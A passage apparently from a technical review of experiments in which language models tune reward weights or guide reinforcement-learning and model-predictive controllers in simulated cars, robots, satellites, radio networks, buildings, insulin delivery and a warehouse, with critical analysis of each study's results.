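| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The model improved faster, while the expert reached a higher peak and then lost most of it. The appendix includes an example prompt whose figures mostly match the expert's results, and it shows why they fell. The expert kept the weight on speed at 1 and raised the penalty for leaving the road from 1 to 10, 20, 50 and then 100. The car nearly always finished its lap when the penalty was 50, but at 100 it ran out of time in 52% of attempts, presumably because that reward made driving fast too risky.

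The differences between the model's later rounds may be due to chance. Afonso and colleagues give uncertainty ranges of about five percentage points, but these treat all 250 attempts as independent. In the expert's last round, the standard deviation between seeds was 43 points, so some seeds must have done well while others failed almost completely. The model's first improvement, from 12.4% to 73.6%, is harder to attribute to chance. It shows that o3 could correct its own poor guess once it received results, but the experiment didn't compare o3 with well-chosen fixed weights or another automatic method.

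Each set of weights also stayed fixed until training converged, so the critic had time to learn the current reward. The experiment was therefore a series of training runs with revisions in between, rather than supervision of a run in progress.

### Choosing a rule instead of writing numbers

Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling, by Huang and colleagues, adjusts the reward within a single run, changing the weighting rule every 100 rounds of training. Before training, GPT-4o writes a set of formulas that turn statistics about the reward components into weights. One formula favours components with high average returns, and another favours those that have improved most since the last check. During training, the model receives the statistics for each component and outputs the number of the formula to use. Ordinary code then calculates the weights and adds 0.5 to each, which helps keep every component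 in the reward.

The critic is also unusual in having a separate branch for each reward component. The program applies the weights only when it combines the branches' advantages. In the radio example, one branch would estimate throughput and another outage. Lowering w from 3 to 1 would leave both estimates correct and change only how the program adds them up. The best policy could still change, but the critic wouldn't have to relearn the scale of the reward.

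Huang and colleagues tested the system on six simulated robots. They compared it with picking a formula at random and with letting GPT-4o write the weights itself.

| Task | Plain PPO | Random formula | Weights written by GPT-4o | Formula chosen by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnymalTerrain (four-legged robot) | 22.26 | 22.61 | 23.01 | 23.64 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 9,503 | 9,302 | 9,281 | 10,118 |
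| ShadowHand (robot hand) | 7,000 | 6,817 | 7,100 | 7,642 |
| Quadcopter | 1,268 | 1,300 | 1,220 | 1,344 |
| AllegroHand (robot hand) | 4,502 | 4,018 | 3,847 | 4,647 |
| Cassie (two-legged robot) | 1.55 | 1.58 | 1.62 | 1.67 |

Choosing a formula gave the best results on all six tasks. Random formulas and weights that GPT-4o wrote directly each beat plain PPO on three tasks and lost to it on the other three. The benefit of changing the weights during training therefore depended on how the system chose them.

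The gains are modest. The full system beat plain PPO by 6.48% on average, but it included an extra reward component that GPT-4o wrote before training. Without that component, the average gain works out to about 4.3%.

Huang and colleagues say that writing weights directly makes training unstable. Results did vary more with direct weights than with chosen formulas on all six tasks, but they varied even more with random formulas. Their results support choosing well from a fixed set of formulas more than they support using formulas in general.

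*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also limits the language model's control over the numbers in the reward. It is closer to Eureka, because the model writes the reward components as code and training restarts every round. Each component's weight combines the model's own suggestion with a measure of how closely that component's reward tracked task performance in the previous run. The system smooths both values across rounds, and it returns to the earlier set of components if every new version performs clearly worse.

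When Liu and colleagues let the model choose and weight the components on its own, scores on three test tasks averaged 63.9% of the full system's. Most of the drop came from a block-stacking task, where the score fell from 0.313 to 0.044 and the full system's results varied widely. On the other two tasks, the model alone reached 94% and 84% of the full system's score.

### A satellite that did worse

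Li (2026), in *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, tested reweighting on a simulated satellite that divides its bandwidth among 19 beams. The reward adds weighted terms for data rate and fairness and subtracts weighted terms for outage, switching and overflowing queues. Traffic moves through urban, maritime, disaster and mixed patterns. When the software detects a change in traffic, it may assign new weights, and PPO continues the same training run with them.

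Li compared fixed weights with weights adjusted by hand-written rules, by a small neural network, and by Qwen3-4B, a small language model that Li had fine-tuned on 1,980 examples from the satellite task.

| Source of the weights | Data rate (Mbps) | Weight changes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 330.7 ± 42.1 | 0 |
| Rules | 343.3 ± 40.1 | 4 |
| Small neural network | 357.9 ± 47.2 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 192.4 ± 71.8 | 7 |

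The language model did much worse than leaving the weights unchanged. On three traffic patterns that were new to the small network, the language model's average fell to 45.3 Mbps, while the network still reached 325.2 Mbps.

In those runs, the language model's weight on outage jumped between about 0.005 and 0.5, a hundredfold difference. The small network kept that weight between 0.94 and 1.57. Li argues that the jumps kept forcing PPO to start learning again.

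Some of the trouble in earlier tests came from a sign error. The reward formula already subtracts the penalties, so when a language model supplied negative weights, the two minus signs cancelled and the controller was rewarded for causing outages. The data rate fell below 50 Mbps, and Li ran four rounds of experiments before finding the error. A verifier that allowed only positive weights would have prevented it.

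### Measuring what each weight does

Li uses causal probing to find out which weights matter. This means changing one weight by 20%, up or down, keeping the other four fixed, training with PPO for 50,000 steps, and measuring the change in data rate. Because only one weight differs, any effect beyond chance must come from that weight.

Raising the switching penalty by 20% added 157 Mbps on one unfamiliar traffic pattern and 130 Mbps on another. Each probe, which raises or lowers one weight, takes a tenth of a full training run. Testing five weights in both directions takes ten probes, so probing one traffic pattern once takes as much training as a full run.

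The reported gains are probably too high. Li reports only the largest improvement for each pattern from three rounds of probing, and results in this simulator vary by tens of megabits between seeds. As with Wu and colleagues' short trials, the highest score may reflect luck or a temporary gain.

Li then trained a network to follow the reward weights that probing recommended, which changed about every 198 steps. This gave 103.3 Mbps, compared with 342.1 Mbps for another network whose reward weights hardly changed. Li concludes that keeping the weights steady matters more than choosing good ones, and that adapting them hurts PPO "regardless of quality".

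This conclusion is too strong, because the two networks also used very different weights. The switching penalty stayed between 0.004 and 0.042 in the steady one, while probing led to a recommended value of 0.96 for one of the patterns. Li reports no run that held the probed weights fixed, so the poor result could have come from the weights themselves.

Another of Li's tests also suggests that frequent weight changes were not the main problem. Limiting the changes to one per 1,000 steps, with gradual transitions, should have helped if they were, but it lowered the data rate from 82.6 to 34.7 Mbps. In the main comparison, the rules and the small network both changed the weights several times and did at least as well as fixed weights.

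### Did random sampling cause the swings?

A language model writes a number in small pieces of text called tokens, and it usually picks each token partly at random. Li blames this randomness for the jumps in the outage weight. The small network always gives the same output for the same input.

Li set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to 0.1. This raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the tenth power, so a token that was twice as likely as another becomes 1,024 times as likely. Sampling could therefore switch the weight between 0.005 and 0.5 only when the model assigned both almost the same probability.

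In a separate test, Li asked a language model for weights five times per traffic pattern. The reported variation was only a few per cent of the average, compared with 87% for the outage weight in the training runs. This is evidence against the sampling explanation, but it isn't decisive, because Li doesn't name the model used in the test and limited how much some of its answers could change.

Li also writes that, for the same input, the language model's answers varied three to five times as much as the network's. That can't be right as stated, since the network always gives the same answer to the same input. The comparison probably includes variation caused by changes in the input.

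The fine-tuning data may also explain this. If most of the 1,980 examples used one of a few standard sets of weights, the model may have learned to switch between those sets instead of choosing values in between. An outage weight that clusters around two values would fit this explanation, but Li doesn't report what the examples contained.

The input could also produce jumps, because the language model receives measurements as a written description, while the network receives numbers. If the description switches from "low" to "high" demand at some threshold, a tiny change in traffic could produce a very different answer. Li does not describe the wording in enough detail to check this.

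Li could separate these explanations by sending the model one fixed description 100 times, which would take about 23 minutes at the reported 14 seconds per answer. If the outage weight still jumped, sampling would be the cause. If it jumped only when the description changed, the cause would be the training data or the input.

The swings may not be the main reason for the poor results. The language model's outage weight was so low that the controller might have done badly even if the weights had been steady. It never rose much above the bottom of the network's range and was usually far below it. Unless the other weights were also much smaller, the controller had little incentive to avoid outages. It did have outages in the language-model runs, but none with the other three methods.

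### New weights in every episode

*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) studies frequent reward changes in teams of simulated agents. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, turns an instruction such as "avoid collisions" into five weights. These weights define a potential function, so they affect only the extra shaping reward.

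The agents learn with QMIX, an off-policy algorithm, so it stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Its replay buffer holds 5,000 episodes and stores each step with the reward calculated at the time. After the reward weights change, QMIX still trains on rewards calculated with the old weights. PPO mostly avoids this problem because it collects new experience for each update.

Keddouri and colleagues compared training without shaping with three ways of using the language model. In the first, the model set new weights for every episode. In the second, it changed the weights only at the start of long training phases. In the third, the weights moved 20% of the way towards the model's latest answer after each episode. The table gives success rates averaged over five seeds.

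| Task | No shaping | New weights every episode | Fixed within phases | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 74.4% | 15.2% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.1% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| SMAC 3m | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

In Simple Spread, where three agents must each cover a different landmark, constant changes to the reward ruined the performance of a team that had worked reasonably well. In the foraging task, agents must cooperate to pick up food and almost never discover this on their own, so any reward shaping helped. In SMAC 3m, a small battle, the team already won nearly every time.

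Keddouri and colleagues propose that the danger depends on how well the agents learn without help, but they call this only a hypothesis because they have one task of each kind. They didn't test fixed, hand-chosen weights, which they acknowledge would plausibly have solved the foraging task too.

Part of their explanation is that changing the potential leaves behind reward that should have cancelled. This doesn't fit the experiment, because the weights changed only between episodes, so the cancellation still worked within each episode. The mixture of old and new rewards in the replay buffer better explains the collapse, though its size is still surprising because the shaping reward was only about 5% as large as the task reward. The algorithm also seems to matter. When Keddouri and colleagues replaced QMIX with a simpler related algorithm, constant changes to the weights lowered success in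 Simple Spread only from 80.0% to 75.2%, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

The success of smoothing suggests that the harm came from differences between the model's answers to the same instruction. Smoothing averaged out these differences but did little to delay a real change of instruction. The weights moved 20% of the remaining distance to a new target each episode, so they covered about 90% of it in ten episodes of a 100,000-episode run. This gives Li's sampling explanation some support from a different system, even at the same low temperature of 0.1.

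The choice of 20% has weaker support. In a trial with one seed per setting, final success was 42.0% with 10% smoothing steps, 86.0% with 20%, 57.5% with 30% and 85.0% with 50%. The pattern is irregular, so much of the variation is probably due to chance.

Keddouri and colleagues also want operators to be able to shift a team's priorities, for example from speed to safety. But their design uses potential-based shaping, which is meant to leave the best policy unchanged. To change that policy, an operator needs to change the task reward itself.

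### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | What happens after a change | What the language model supplies | How often | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | PPO trains to convergence | Four weights | Once per training run | Success rose from 12.4% to 80.4% |
| Six robots | The run continues with a separate critic branch for each component | The number of a formula | 10 to 30 choices per run | Best on all six tasks |
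| Satellite | The run continues with the existing critic | Five weights | 7 changes per run | 192.4 Mbps, against 330.7 with fixed weights |
| Simple Spread | The run continues with old rewards in the buffer | Five weights | Up to once per episode | 15.2%, against 74.4% without shaping |

Frequent changes to the reward weights seem to explain the failure in Simple Spread, since the same model helped when the weights stayed fixed for longer. They don't explain the satellite result, where the weights changed only seven times.

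Having the language model write the weights directly doesn't explain the difference either. The racing car improved with weights that o3 wrote. In the robot experiments, directly written weights eliminated the benefit of reweighting and made performance noticeably worse on two tasks, but they did far less harm than in the satellite's collapse.

The results fit better with how each system handled what it had learned under earlier rewards. The racing car had time to learn each new reward, and the robots' separate critic branches remained valid when the weights changed. The satellite's critic and the replay buffer in Simple Spread both kept values calculated with earlier weights.

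Even so, carrying over old estimates does not always cause a collapse. Rao and Advani's supervisor changed reward weights during PPO runs and the arm recovered, although their verifier limited the size of each change and the original settings were poor. A hundredfold jump in one weight is a much bigger disturbance. Smaller changes and a minimum time between them are therefore plausible remedies.

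Both failures also involved small language models, with three or four billion parameters, while the racing car and robot experiments used o3 and GPT-4o. A larger model might have chosen better or steadier weights for the satellite. None of the experiments varied only the model or only the treatment of old estimates, so the cause of the failures remains uncertain.

Reward weights affect behaviour only through learning. Keddouri and colleagues gave ten different instructions to a Simple Spread team whose policy was frozen, and its success rate was 85% every time. When they resumed training under three new sets of fixed weights, the success rate fell from 80% to almost zero within 5,000 episodes. They attribute the drop to the change of reward, but restarting the training may have caused it, since they report no run that resumed with the old weights.

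## Supervising a controller in operation

After training, engineers often freeze the controller's weights and deploy it. A supervisor then has fewer useful settings to change, and no later training can make up for a bad one. The controller is now running a plant (the process under control, such as a heating system or a radio network), so a mistake immediately affects rooms or phone connections. Some controllers act several times a second, while the language models supervising them mostly take one to three seconds to answer, so these controllers must keep acting before the supervisor responds.

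### Why a frozen policy ignores its reward

New reward weights made no difference to Keddouri and colleagues' frozen team, because a trained policy computes its action from the state alone:

action = π( state )

This formula doesn't include the reward. Suppose the radio controller from the earlier example learned policy A when the weight on outage was 1. If a supervisor now raises the weight to 3, policy B becomes the better choice, but the controller keeps following A and users get the same service as before.

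Retraining would make the new weight count, but it takes time, and retraining on the plant itself means trying out poor actions on real users. The alternative is to make the weight one of the policy's inputs:

action = π( state, w )

The controller then has to train with many values of w. If it trained with values from 0.5 to 4, it could learn to follow A below 2 and B above 2, and it would switch as soon as the supervisor moved w past 2. A policy trained only with w at 1 would not have learned how to respond sensibly when w is 3.

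Operating settings, such as a speed cap or the choice of controller, avoid the problem because they act outside the network.

### A penalty that the policy can observe

Shokouhi and Wong (2026), in *Agentic AI for Intent-driven Optimization in Cell-free O-RAN*, make the penalty an input. They simulate a cell-free mobile network, in which several small radio units serve each phone together instead of one tower covering each area. O-RAN (open radio access network) is an architecture that splits a base station into components from different vendors and lets outside software control them. The operator wants to save energy by switching off units while still giving every user a minimum data rate.

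A reinforcement-learning program, trained with a multi-agent version of PPO, switches each of 50 units on or off. Its reward is

− (share of units switched on) − (average of λ × shortfall over all users) − (share of units that just changed state)

The policy also receives tanh(λ × shortfall) as an input for each user. The shortfall is the gap between the minimum data rate and the user's actual rate, λ is that user's penalty coefficient, and tanh maps any positive number to a value between 0 and 1. Raising λ therefore changes the trained policy's input, and the policy can respond by switching on units near that user.

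The formula also limits this effect. If a user has no shortfall, the input is 0 whatever λ is. If λ × shortfall is already 3, the input is 0.995, so doubling λ raises it by only 0.005.

Several language-model agents supervise this program and choose only some of the numbers in the system. GPT-5 turns the operator's request into an objective and a set of minimum rates. Three other agents share a small model, Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned on GPT-5's answers. One manages user priorities, another manages the penalties and calls the reinforcement-learning program, and the third monitors data rates.

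| Number | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier μ | Gives a user extra priority | Language model |
| Priority weight α | Sets how much a user counts when the units share out their signal | Formula: α = U′ + μ |
| Penalty coefficient λ | Makes a user's shortfall count more | Language model |
| On or off | Activates each radio unit | Reinforcement-learning policy |
| Signal pattern | Determines each unit's transmission to each user | Formulas, from α and the active units |

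U′ measures how much the objective improves when a user gets slightly more data. If the objective is the total data rate, U′ is 1 for every user, so a multiplier μ of 0.5 gives a priority weight α of 1.5. The agent does this addition itself, but once it has picked μ, the formula determines α.

Shokouhi and Wong compared the system with three baselines, with every user guaranteed at least 10 megabits per second. One baseline left every unit on. Another was a greedy rule that adds the strongest remaining unit for each user until the user reaches the minimum rate. The system kept up to 41.93% fewer units on than this rule. The most informative baseline kept the reinforcement-learning program but raised μ and λ together by formula. With this formula, λ grew before the priorities had settled, and the program switched on many unnecessary units.

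The monitoring agent avoids this by asking for more priority first, and for a higher penalty only if the priority is already high. Much of the gain may come from that order, which a short script could also follow. Shokouhi and Wong did not test such a script.

In one of their demonstrations, a user's data rate is below the guaranteed level for much of the time the agents spend searching for settings. At step 10, the operator asks for energy saving and a guaranteed 50 megabits per second for user 3. The program switches off several units, and user 3's rate falls. The agents raise that user's priority, but it takes them until step 24 to establish that this won't be enough and that λ must go up too. The system stores the final coefficients, so it can skip the search the next time the operator makes the same request.

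### Slow guidance for a fast controller

*LLM-hRIC* (Bao, Yun and colleagues, 2025) also simulates an open radio network, but its language model suggests an action instead of setting a penalty. Three large base stations each divide their transmission power among six small ones. Every 2 seconds, Llama 3.1 8B proposes a division for each large station. Every 200 milliseconds, a controller trained with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, chooses the division the station uses. The model's proposal is part of the controller's state, along with current signal strength and the number of users.

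The controller therefore acts about ten times on each proposal. Radio signals fluctuate too quickly for the language model to follow, so its prompt contains average signal strengths, and the controller handles the fast changes. The language model answered in under 1.5 seconds and the controller in under 0.07 milliseconds, roughly 20,000 times faster.

Training has three phases. At first the station follows the language model's proposal with some random noise added, so the controller learns from reasonable examples. Then the program blends the two:

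power = w × proposal + (1 − w) × controller's choice

and lowers w gradually from 1 to 0. After that the controller decides alone, with the proposal still among its inputs. The gradual handover matters. With w at 0 from the start of the second phase, training failed, and with w held at 0.9 it stagnated.

The system delivered more data than an equal division of power did, and more than two versions of the same controller that explored with random noise instead of guidance. Bao and colleagues plot these results but don't state the size of the gain. They attribute the gain to better exploration, which would mean that the language model helped mainly during training. They don't report testing the finished controller without the proposals, which would show whether it still needs them in operation.

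### Choosing between trained controllers

Replacing a controller also works with frozen policies. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology trained four controllers for a simulated house, using PPO, SAC, DDPG and A2C. Every five minutes, each controller outputs a setting for how hard the heat pump should work. A language model then either selects one controller or assigns weights to two, and the program takes the weighted average of their settings. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, settings of 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.38.

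The reward favors a comfortable temperature and low electricity cost. PPO alone averaged 221.4 over ten simulated days, SAC 198.1, A2C 196.3 and DDPG 182.7.

| Language model | Selecting one controller | Weighting two controllers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 232.7 | 228.9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 231.3 | 224.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 208.4 | 216.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 204.5 | 206.4 |

GPT-4.1 beat PPO by 5.1%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance when compared on matched days (p = 0.0019). But in Demirel and colleagues' own results, both small models, including Llama-3.1-8B, did worse than PPO in both modes. This contradicts their claim that both modes consistently outperformed the standalone controllers.

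The prompt also makes the choice easier by listing the reward that each proposal would earn in the next step. One line of code could pick the proposal with the highest reward, but the comparison doesn't include that rule. The language model keeps no record of earlier decisions, so it works much like the skill-selecting model in Hösch and colleagues' video game.

Demirel and colleagues then varied the randomness of the two small models' answers by combining seven temperatures from 0 to 1.2 with eleven thresholds for nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. The reward varied little across the 77 combinations. When Mistral selected a controller, its average reward ranged from 209.8 to 214.1, while the standard deviation between episodes was over 20. The best temperature also differed between the models when they weighted controllers,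 at 0.2 for Mistral and 1.0 for Llama.

The settings had more effect on whether the program could use the answers. PPO takes over for a step if two answers in a row fail their checks. At the highest temperature and with no tokens excluded, 5.97% of Llama's answers in weighting mode were invalid, and PPO took over in 9.31% of steps. These figures are inconsistent, because at two invalid answers per takeover, a 9.31% takeover rate implies that at least 17% of answers were invalid. At a temperature of 0.6, the reported takeover rate was still 7% to 8%, although no answers were counted as invalid.

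A likely explanation is that the invalid answers include only those with broken formatting, while PPO also took over when the weights broke a rule, such as by not adding up to 1. If so, Llama gave a well-formatted but unusable answer about once in every twelve or thirteen steps. Since PPO outperformed Llama, having PPO take over at those steps may have raised the score.

### Limiting the controller's choices

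A language model can also decide which actions the controller may take. *Hierarchical Control Framework Integrating Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to cooling a simulated office with seven zones. Each zone has a fan with four speeds, so there are 4⁷, or 16,384, possible combinations every five minutes. A fine-tuned Llama model lists the acceptable speeds for each fan, and a DQN controller picks the allowed combination it rates highest. Over one representative day, the lists left an average of 3,021 combinations.

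| Controller | Occupants predicted to be uncomfortable | Energy per day (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B alone | 27.72% | 134.46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 15.56% | 157.42 |
| PPO alone | 13.59% | 152.53 |
| DQN alone | 11.98% | 157.13 |
| DQN with the fine-tuned model's limits | 7.30% | 140.90 |

The limits helped even before any learning took place. When a program picked fan speeds at random for a day, restricting it to acceptable speeds lowered the share of uncomfortable occupants from 26.5% to 20.1% and cut energy use by 22%.

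The fine-tuning data came from sixteen days of records at a real office in August 2021. For each recorded moment, a script found the 50 most similar moments and marked a fan speed as acceptable if the building had used it in at least 5% of them. The language model learned to reproduce these lists of acceptable speeds. The script could therefore supply the limits without the model, but the main comparison doesn't include that option.

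This method also makes the controller depend on what the building's staff did in the past, because DQN probably can't choose a good combination that they never tried in similar weather. The language model isn't a supervisor in the strict sense, since it works from temperatures and occupancy, not from DQN's performance.

### Averaging two insulin doses

*Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, by Lops, Ramdan and colleagues, combines a PPO controller with a small language model, Falcon-RW-1B, but neither supervises the other. Every three minutes, the controller proposes an insulin rate for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The language model also recommends a dose, and a fixed rule merges the two, using the width of PPO's bell curve of possible actions as a rough sign of uncertainty.

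| Condition | Rate before safety checks |
|---|---|
| Narrow curve (0.01 or less), and the two rates differ by less than 0.01 units per minute | PPO's rate |
| Wide curve (0.05 or more) | 40% PPO, 60% language model |
| Anything else | The average of the two |

Under the rule Lops and colleagues use, the language model's recommendation gets at least half the weight whenever it differs from PPO's rate by 0.01 or more. A confident PPO therefore keeps its own rate only if the two differ by less than that, although the paper says PPO mostly determines the dose when it is confident.

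That recommendation contains little medical knowledge. Lops and colleagues fine-tuned the model on artificial examples in which the dose was

0.05 × (glucose − 100) + random noise

with negative doses set to zero. At a glucose level of 160 mg/dL, this gives 3 units, which the program spreads over 15 minutes as 0.2 units per minute. If PPO proposes 0.1, the merged rate is 0.15 or 0.16. The prompt also contains the time of day and any meal the patient has announced, but neither affects the dose in the examples. A line of code could apply the same formula without the noise.

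After the merge, ordinary code stops insulin when glucose is below 90 mg/dL and limits how quickly the insulin rate may change. Lops and colleagues compared the combination with PPO and with PID on ten virtual adults for 20 simulated days each. PID is a classical controller that reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

| | PID | PPO | PPO with the language model |
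|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the healthy range | 59.2% | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| Time below it | 22.7% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| Time above it | 18.3% | 25.5% | 10.6% |
| Insulin per day (units) | 20.7 | 49.6 | 56.9 |

Both baselines were fairly weak. PPO had trained for only sixteen simulated days, and PID used the simulator's default settings. The combination also delivered about 15% more insulin than PPO, and Lops and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the improvement.

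The averages hide harm to individual patients. The fourth virtual adult's time below the healthy range fell from 20.7% of the day to none, but the fifth's rose from 0.3% to 11.3%, or from about four minutes a day to 2.7 hours. Low blood sugar is a more immediate danger than high blood sugar. A controller that runs a real pump has to be safe for each patient, so an average over ten isn't enough to judge it.

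### Moving the supervisor's decisions into a tree

A delay of a few seconds matters little to a heat pump. The language models in the Karlsruhe study took between 1.0 and 3.3 seconds to respond, at most about 1% of the five minutes between decisions. In LLM-hRIC, Llama took 1.5 seconds, three-quarters of its 2-second interval. Shokouhi and Wong give no response times, although three of their agents run in a part of the network meant for decisions that take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second.

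Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, deal with the delay by phasing out the language model. Their system supervises a simulated warehouse robot whose controller uses model predictive control, not reinforcement learning. Five times a second, the controller uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to compute the best movement for the next 4 seconds. The robot can get stuck when an obstacle missing from the map blocks its planned route, because the controller doesn't plan far enough ahead to find a way round.

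Every 2 seconds, the supervisor receives a report and may plan a new route, wait, turn the robot, resume the route or call a person. At first a language model, GPT-6 Luna, makes this choice while the robot keeps moving. Software categorizes each report by features such as how long the robot has stood still and whether the obstacle moves. It stores the model's answer as a rule in a decision tree, a series of simple tests that ends in an action. Once the model has confirmed a rule in two separate attempts, the tree handles matching reports without the model.

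Ceder and colleagues compared the options on 20 new layouts in which the controller always got stuck without help. An attempt ended correctly if the robot reached its goal, or called a person when no route existed. A model call took a median of 1.5 seconds, while the tree took about 6 microseconds.

| Supervisor | Correct endings out of 20 | Model calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
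| Language model alone | 16.3 | 24.6 |
| Hand-written rules | 18 | 0 |
| Finished tree | 18.3 | 0 |

The tree matched the hand-written rules and reached the goal about 10% sooner. The language model did somewhat worse on its own, perhaps partly because its decisions took effect nearly eight control steps after the report. Building the tree took 73 to 81 model calls over 200 practice layouts. The designers had already supplied the categories, their thresholds and the list of recoveries, so the language model only had to match recoveries to situations.

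Bad advice also stays in a tree until something removes it. GPT-6 Luna's advice was to wait for every pedestrian, which appeared to work because pedestrians usually walk on. Ceder and colleagues checked such rules by re-running each attempt in the simulator with one recovery left out. Their program retired the rule after finding ten waits that were unnecessary or harmful and none that was clearly needed. When the program queried the language model about pedestrians again, the model tended to give the same advice, and the retired rule came back in two runs on repeated layouts. During training, Wu and colleagues' unchanged copy serves the same purpose as these re-runs.

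Even with these checks, only 41% of the recoveries ordered during practice were necessary, compared with 67% for the hand-written rules. The method also needs a simulator that can repeat an attempt exactly, which isn't possible in a real warehouse.

Even with faster answers, the supervisor checks the robot only once every 2 seconds, and a pedestrian can close in within one or two. Ceder and colleagues therefore switched off the supervisor's collision response and left the controller to avoid pedestrians. They didn't try a tree like this above a reinforcement-learning controller, but it could presumably work there too, since it acts only by changing the path the controller follows.

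### How close these systems are to use

All six experiments ran in simulation. Zhong and colleagues came closest to a physical test by calibrating their simulator with measurements from the office. Bao and colleagues say that a hardware demonstration has to wait until open-source radio platforms have mature enough interfaces, and Ceder and colleagues leave tests on a real robot to future work.

Buildings should be one of the easier places to start, since rooms warm and cool slowly. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published between 2023 and March 2026. Even there, only four studies had reached the pilot stage and none reported sustained operation. The reviewers judged no study ready for industry now, three ready in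 the near term and 63 suitable only for research.

The review covers more than supervision, and nearly half of its studies concern energy modelling. For control, Neubauer and colleagues recommend trials in which language models tidy up sensor names, help operators find information in manuals, or advise people who run physics-based controllers. They leave fast control to established methods. In one of their examples, though, a language model in a real office issued the temperature settings itself, based on heat maps, sensor data and occupants' comments.

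Some reinforcement-learning controllers have run in real buildings, and Zhong and colleagues cite one that cut energy use by about 40%, but Neubauer and colleagues find that routine use remains limited. Old buildings have inconsistent sensor names and missing records, so connecting a controller often costs more than it would save. Operators also hesitate to trust a controller they can't interpret or override. A language model might help with the records and with explaining the controller's decisions. As a supervisor, though, it would depend on the same sensors and add a second system whose decisions operators have to check.

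## Whether the supervisor uses its evidence and beats simpler tuners

A supervised run can go well because the supervisor diagnosed the problem from the telemetry, or because it applied sensible defaults learned before the run began. Either explanation could account for the robot arm's supervisor moving the policy's learning rate towards 0.0003.

If the results came from the language model's defaults, an engineer could ask it for a recipe once, before training, and skip the other 23 decisions.

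### Shuffling the feedback

Researchers can separate the explanations by giving the supervisor false feedback. Suppose a supervisor tries three learning rates for the arm, one per run, and then has to choose a fourth. Before it chooses, researchers randomly reassign the three results among those rates.

| Learning rate | True safe success | Safe success after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 12% | 70% |
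| 0.001 | 45% | 12% |
| 0.0003 | 70% | 45% |

A supervisor that uses its evidence would search near 0.0003 with the true results and near 0.003 with the shuffled ones, while one that relies on defaults would choose something near 0.0003 both times. Both prompts have the same numbers and format, so a consistent change in the decision must come from how the results are matched to the settings.

If shuffling the feedback doesn't change performance, the language model may not be using it, or the feedback may be too noisy to help any method. Researchers can tell which by giving the same information to a method known to learn from results. If shuffling does lower performance, the drop may overstate the feedback's value, because false results can mislead a supervisor that relies on them. Removing the feedback measures its value better, although it also shortens the prompt.

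Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, ran the shuffled test on a search for "hits", genes that strongly affect some property of a cell when researchers switch them off. In each of five rounds, a language model picks 128 genes from more than 18,000. A program looks up their effects in an existing dataset and adds them to the prompt. In the shuffled version, the program pairs genes with other genes' results.

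| Language model | Hits with true feedback | Hits with shuffled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

These are averages over five datasets, with five runs on each. Shuffling didn't lower the average for any of the three models, and the shuffled version did better in 9 of the 15 model-dataset pairs.

Picking 640 of 18,000 genes at random would find about 31 hits per dataset. Qwen did no better than that, and Llama did only a little better. Claude found far more, but apparently because of its prior knowledge of the genes.

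The feedback did contain useful information in at least some datasets. Gupta and colleagues gave the same feedback to two statistical methods that represented each gene by the language model's internal encoding. One was a form of Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and tries the options that look most promising or most informative. On one dataset it found 147.8 hits, compared with 39.4 for Llama. The other method, linear UCB, beat Qwen on all five datasets but Llama on only three.

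Gupta and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the statistical methods consistently outperformed the language models, because Llama beat both of those methods on one dataset. The results for Bayesian optimization are also identical in the Llama and Qwen comparisons, although the encodings should have differed, so one set may be a copying mistake.

### Removing the feedback

Removing telemetry did lower performance in a more recent system, *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Here the agent in training is itself a language model, from the Qwen3 family, which learns to answer questions in fields such as chemistry and music theory. The supervisor, a Claude Opus model, reads the reward along with diagnostics such as KL divergence, entropy and the size of the weight corrections. It then chooses a saved checkpoint and new settings for the next phase of training.

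In the removal test, Claude Opus 4.8 supervised the training of Qwen3-0.6B on music theory. The trained model answered 61.5% of the test questions correctly when the supervisor received all the diagnostics, and 49.5% when the supervisor received only the reward. Training with default settings and no search reached 44.0%.

The drop of 12 percentage points is a difference of 24 questions out of 200. The small sample alone gives it a standard error of about 5 points. Variation between training runs adds more uncertainty, and Fang and colleagues report no spread for this test. The diagnostics probably helped, but how much is uncertain. The choice of supervising model also mattered, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reaching 55.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching only 39.5%, which is lower than the score with default settings.

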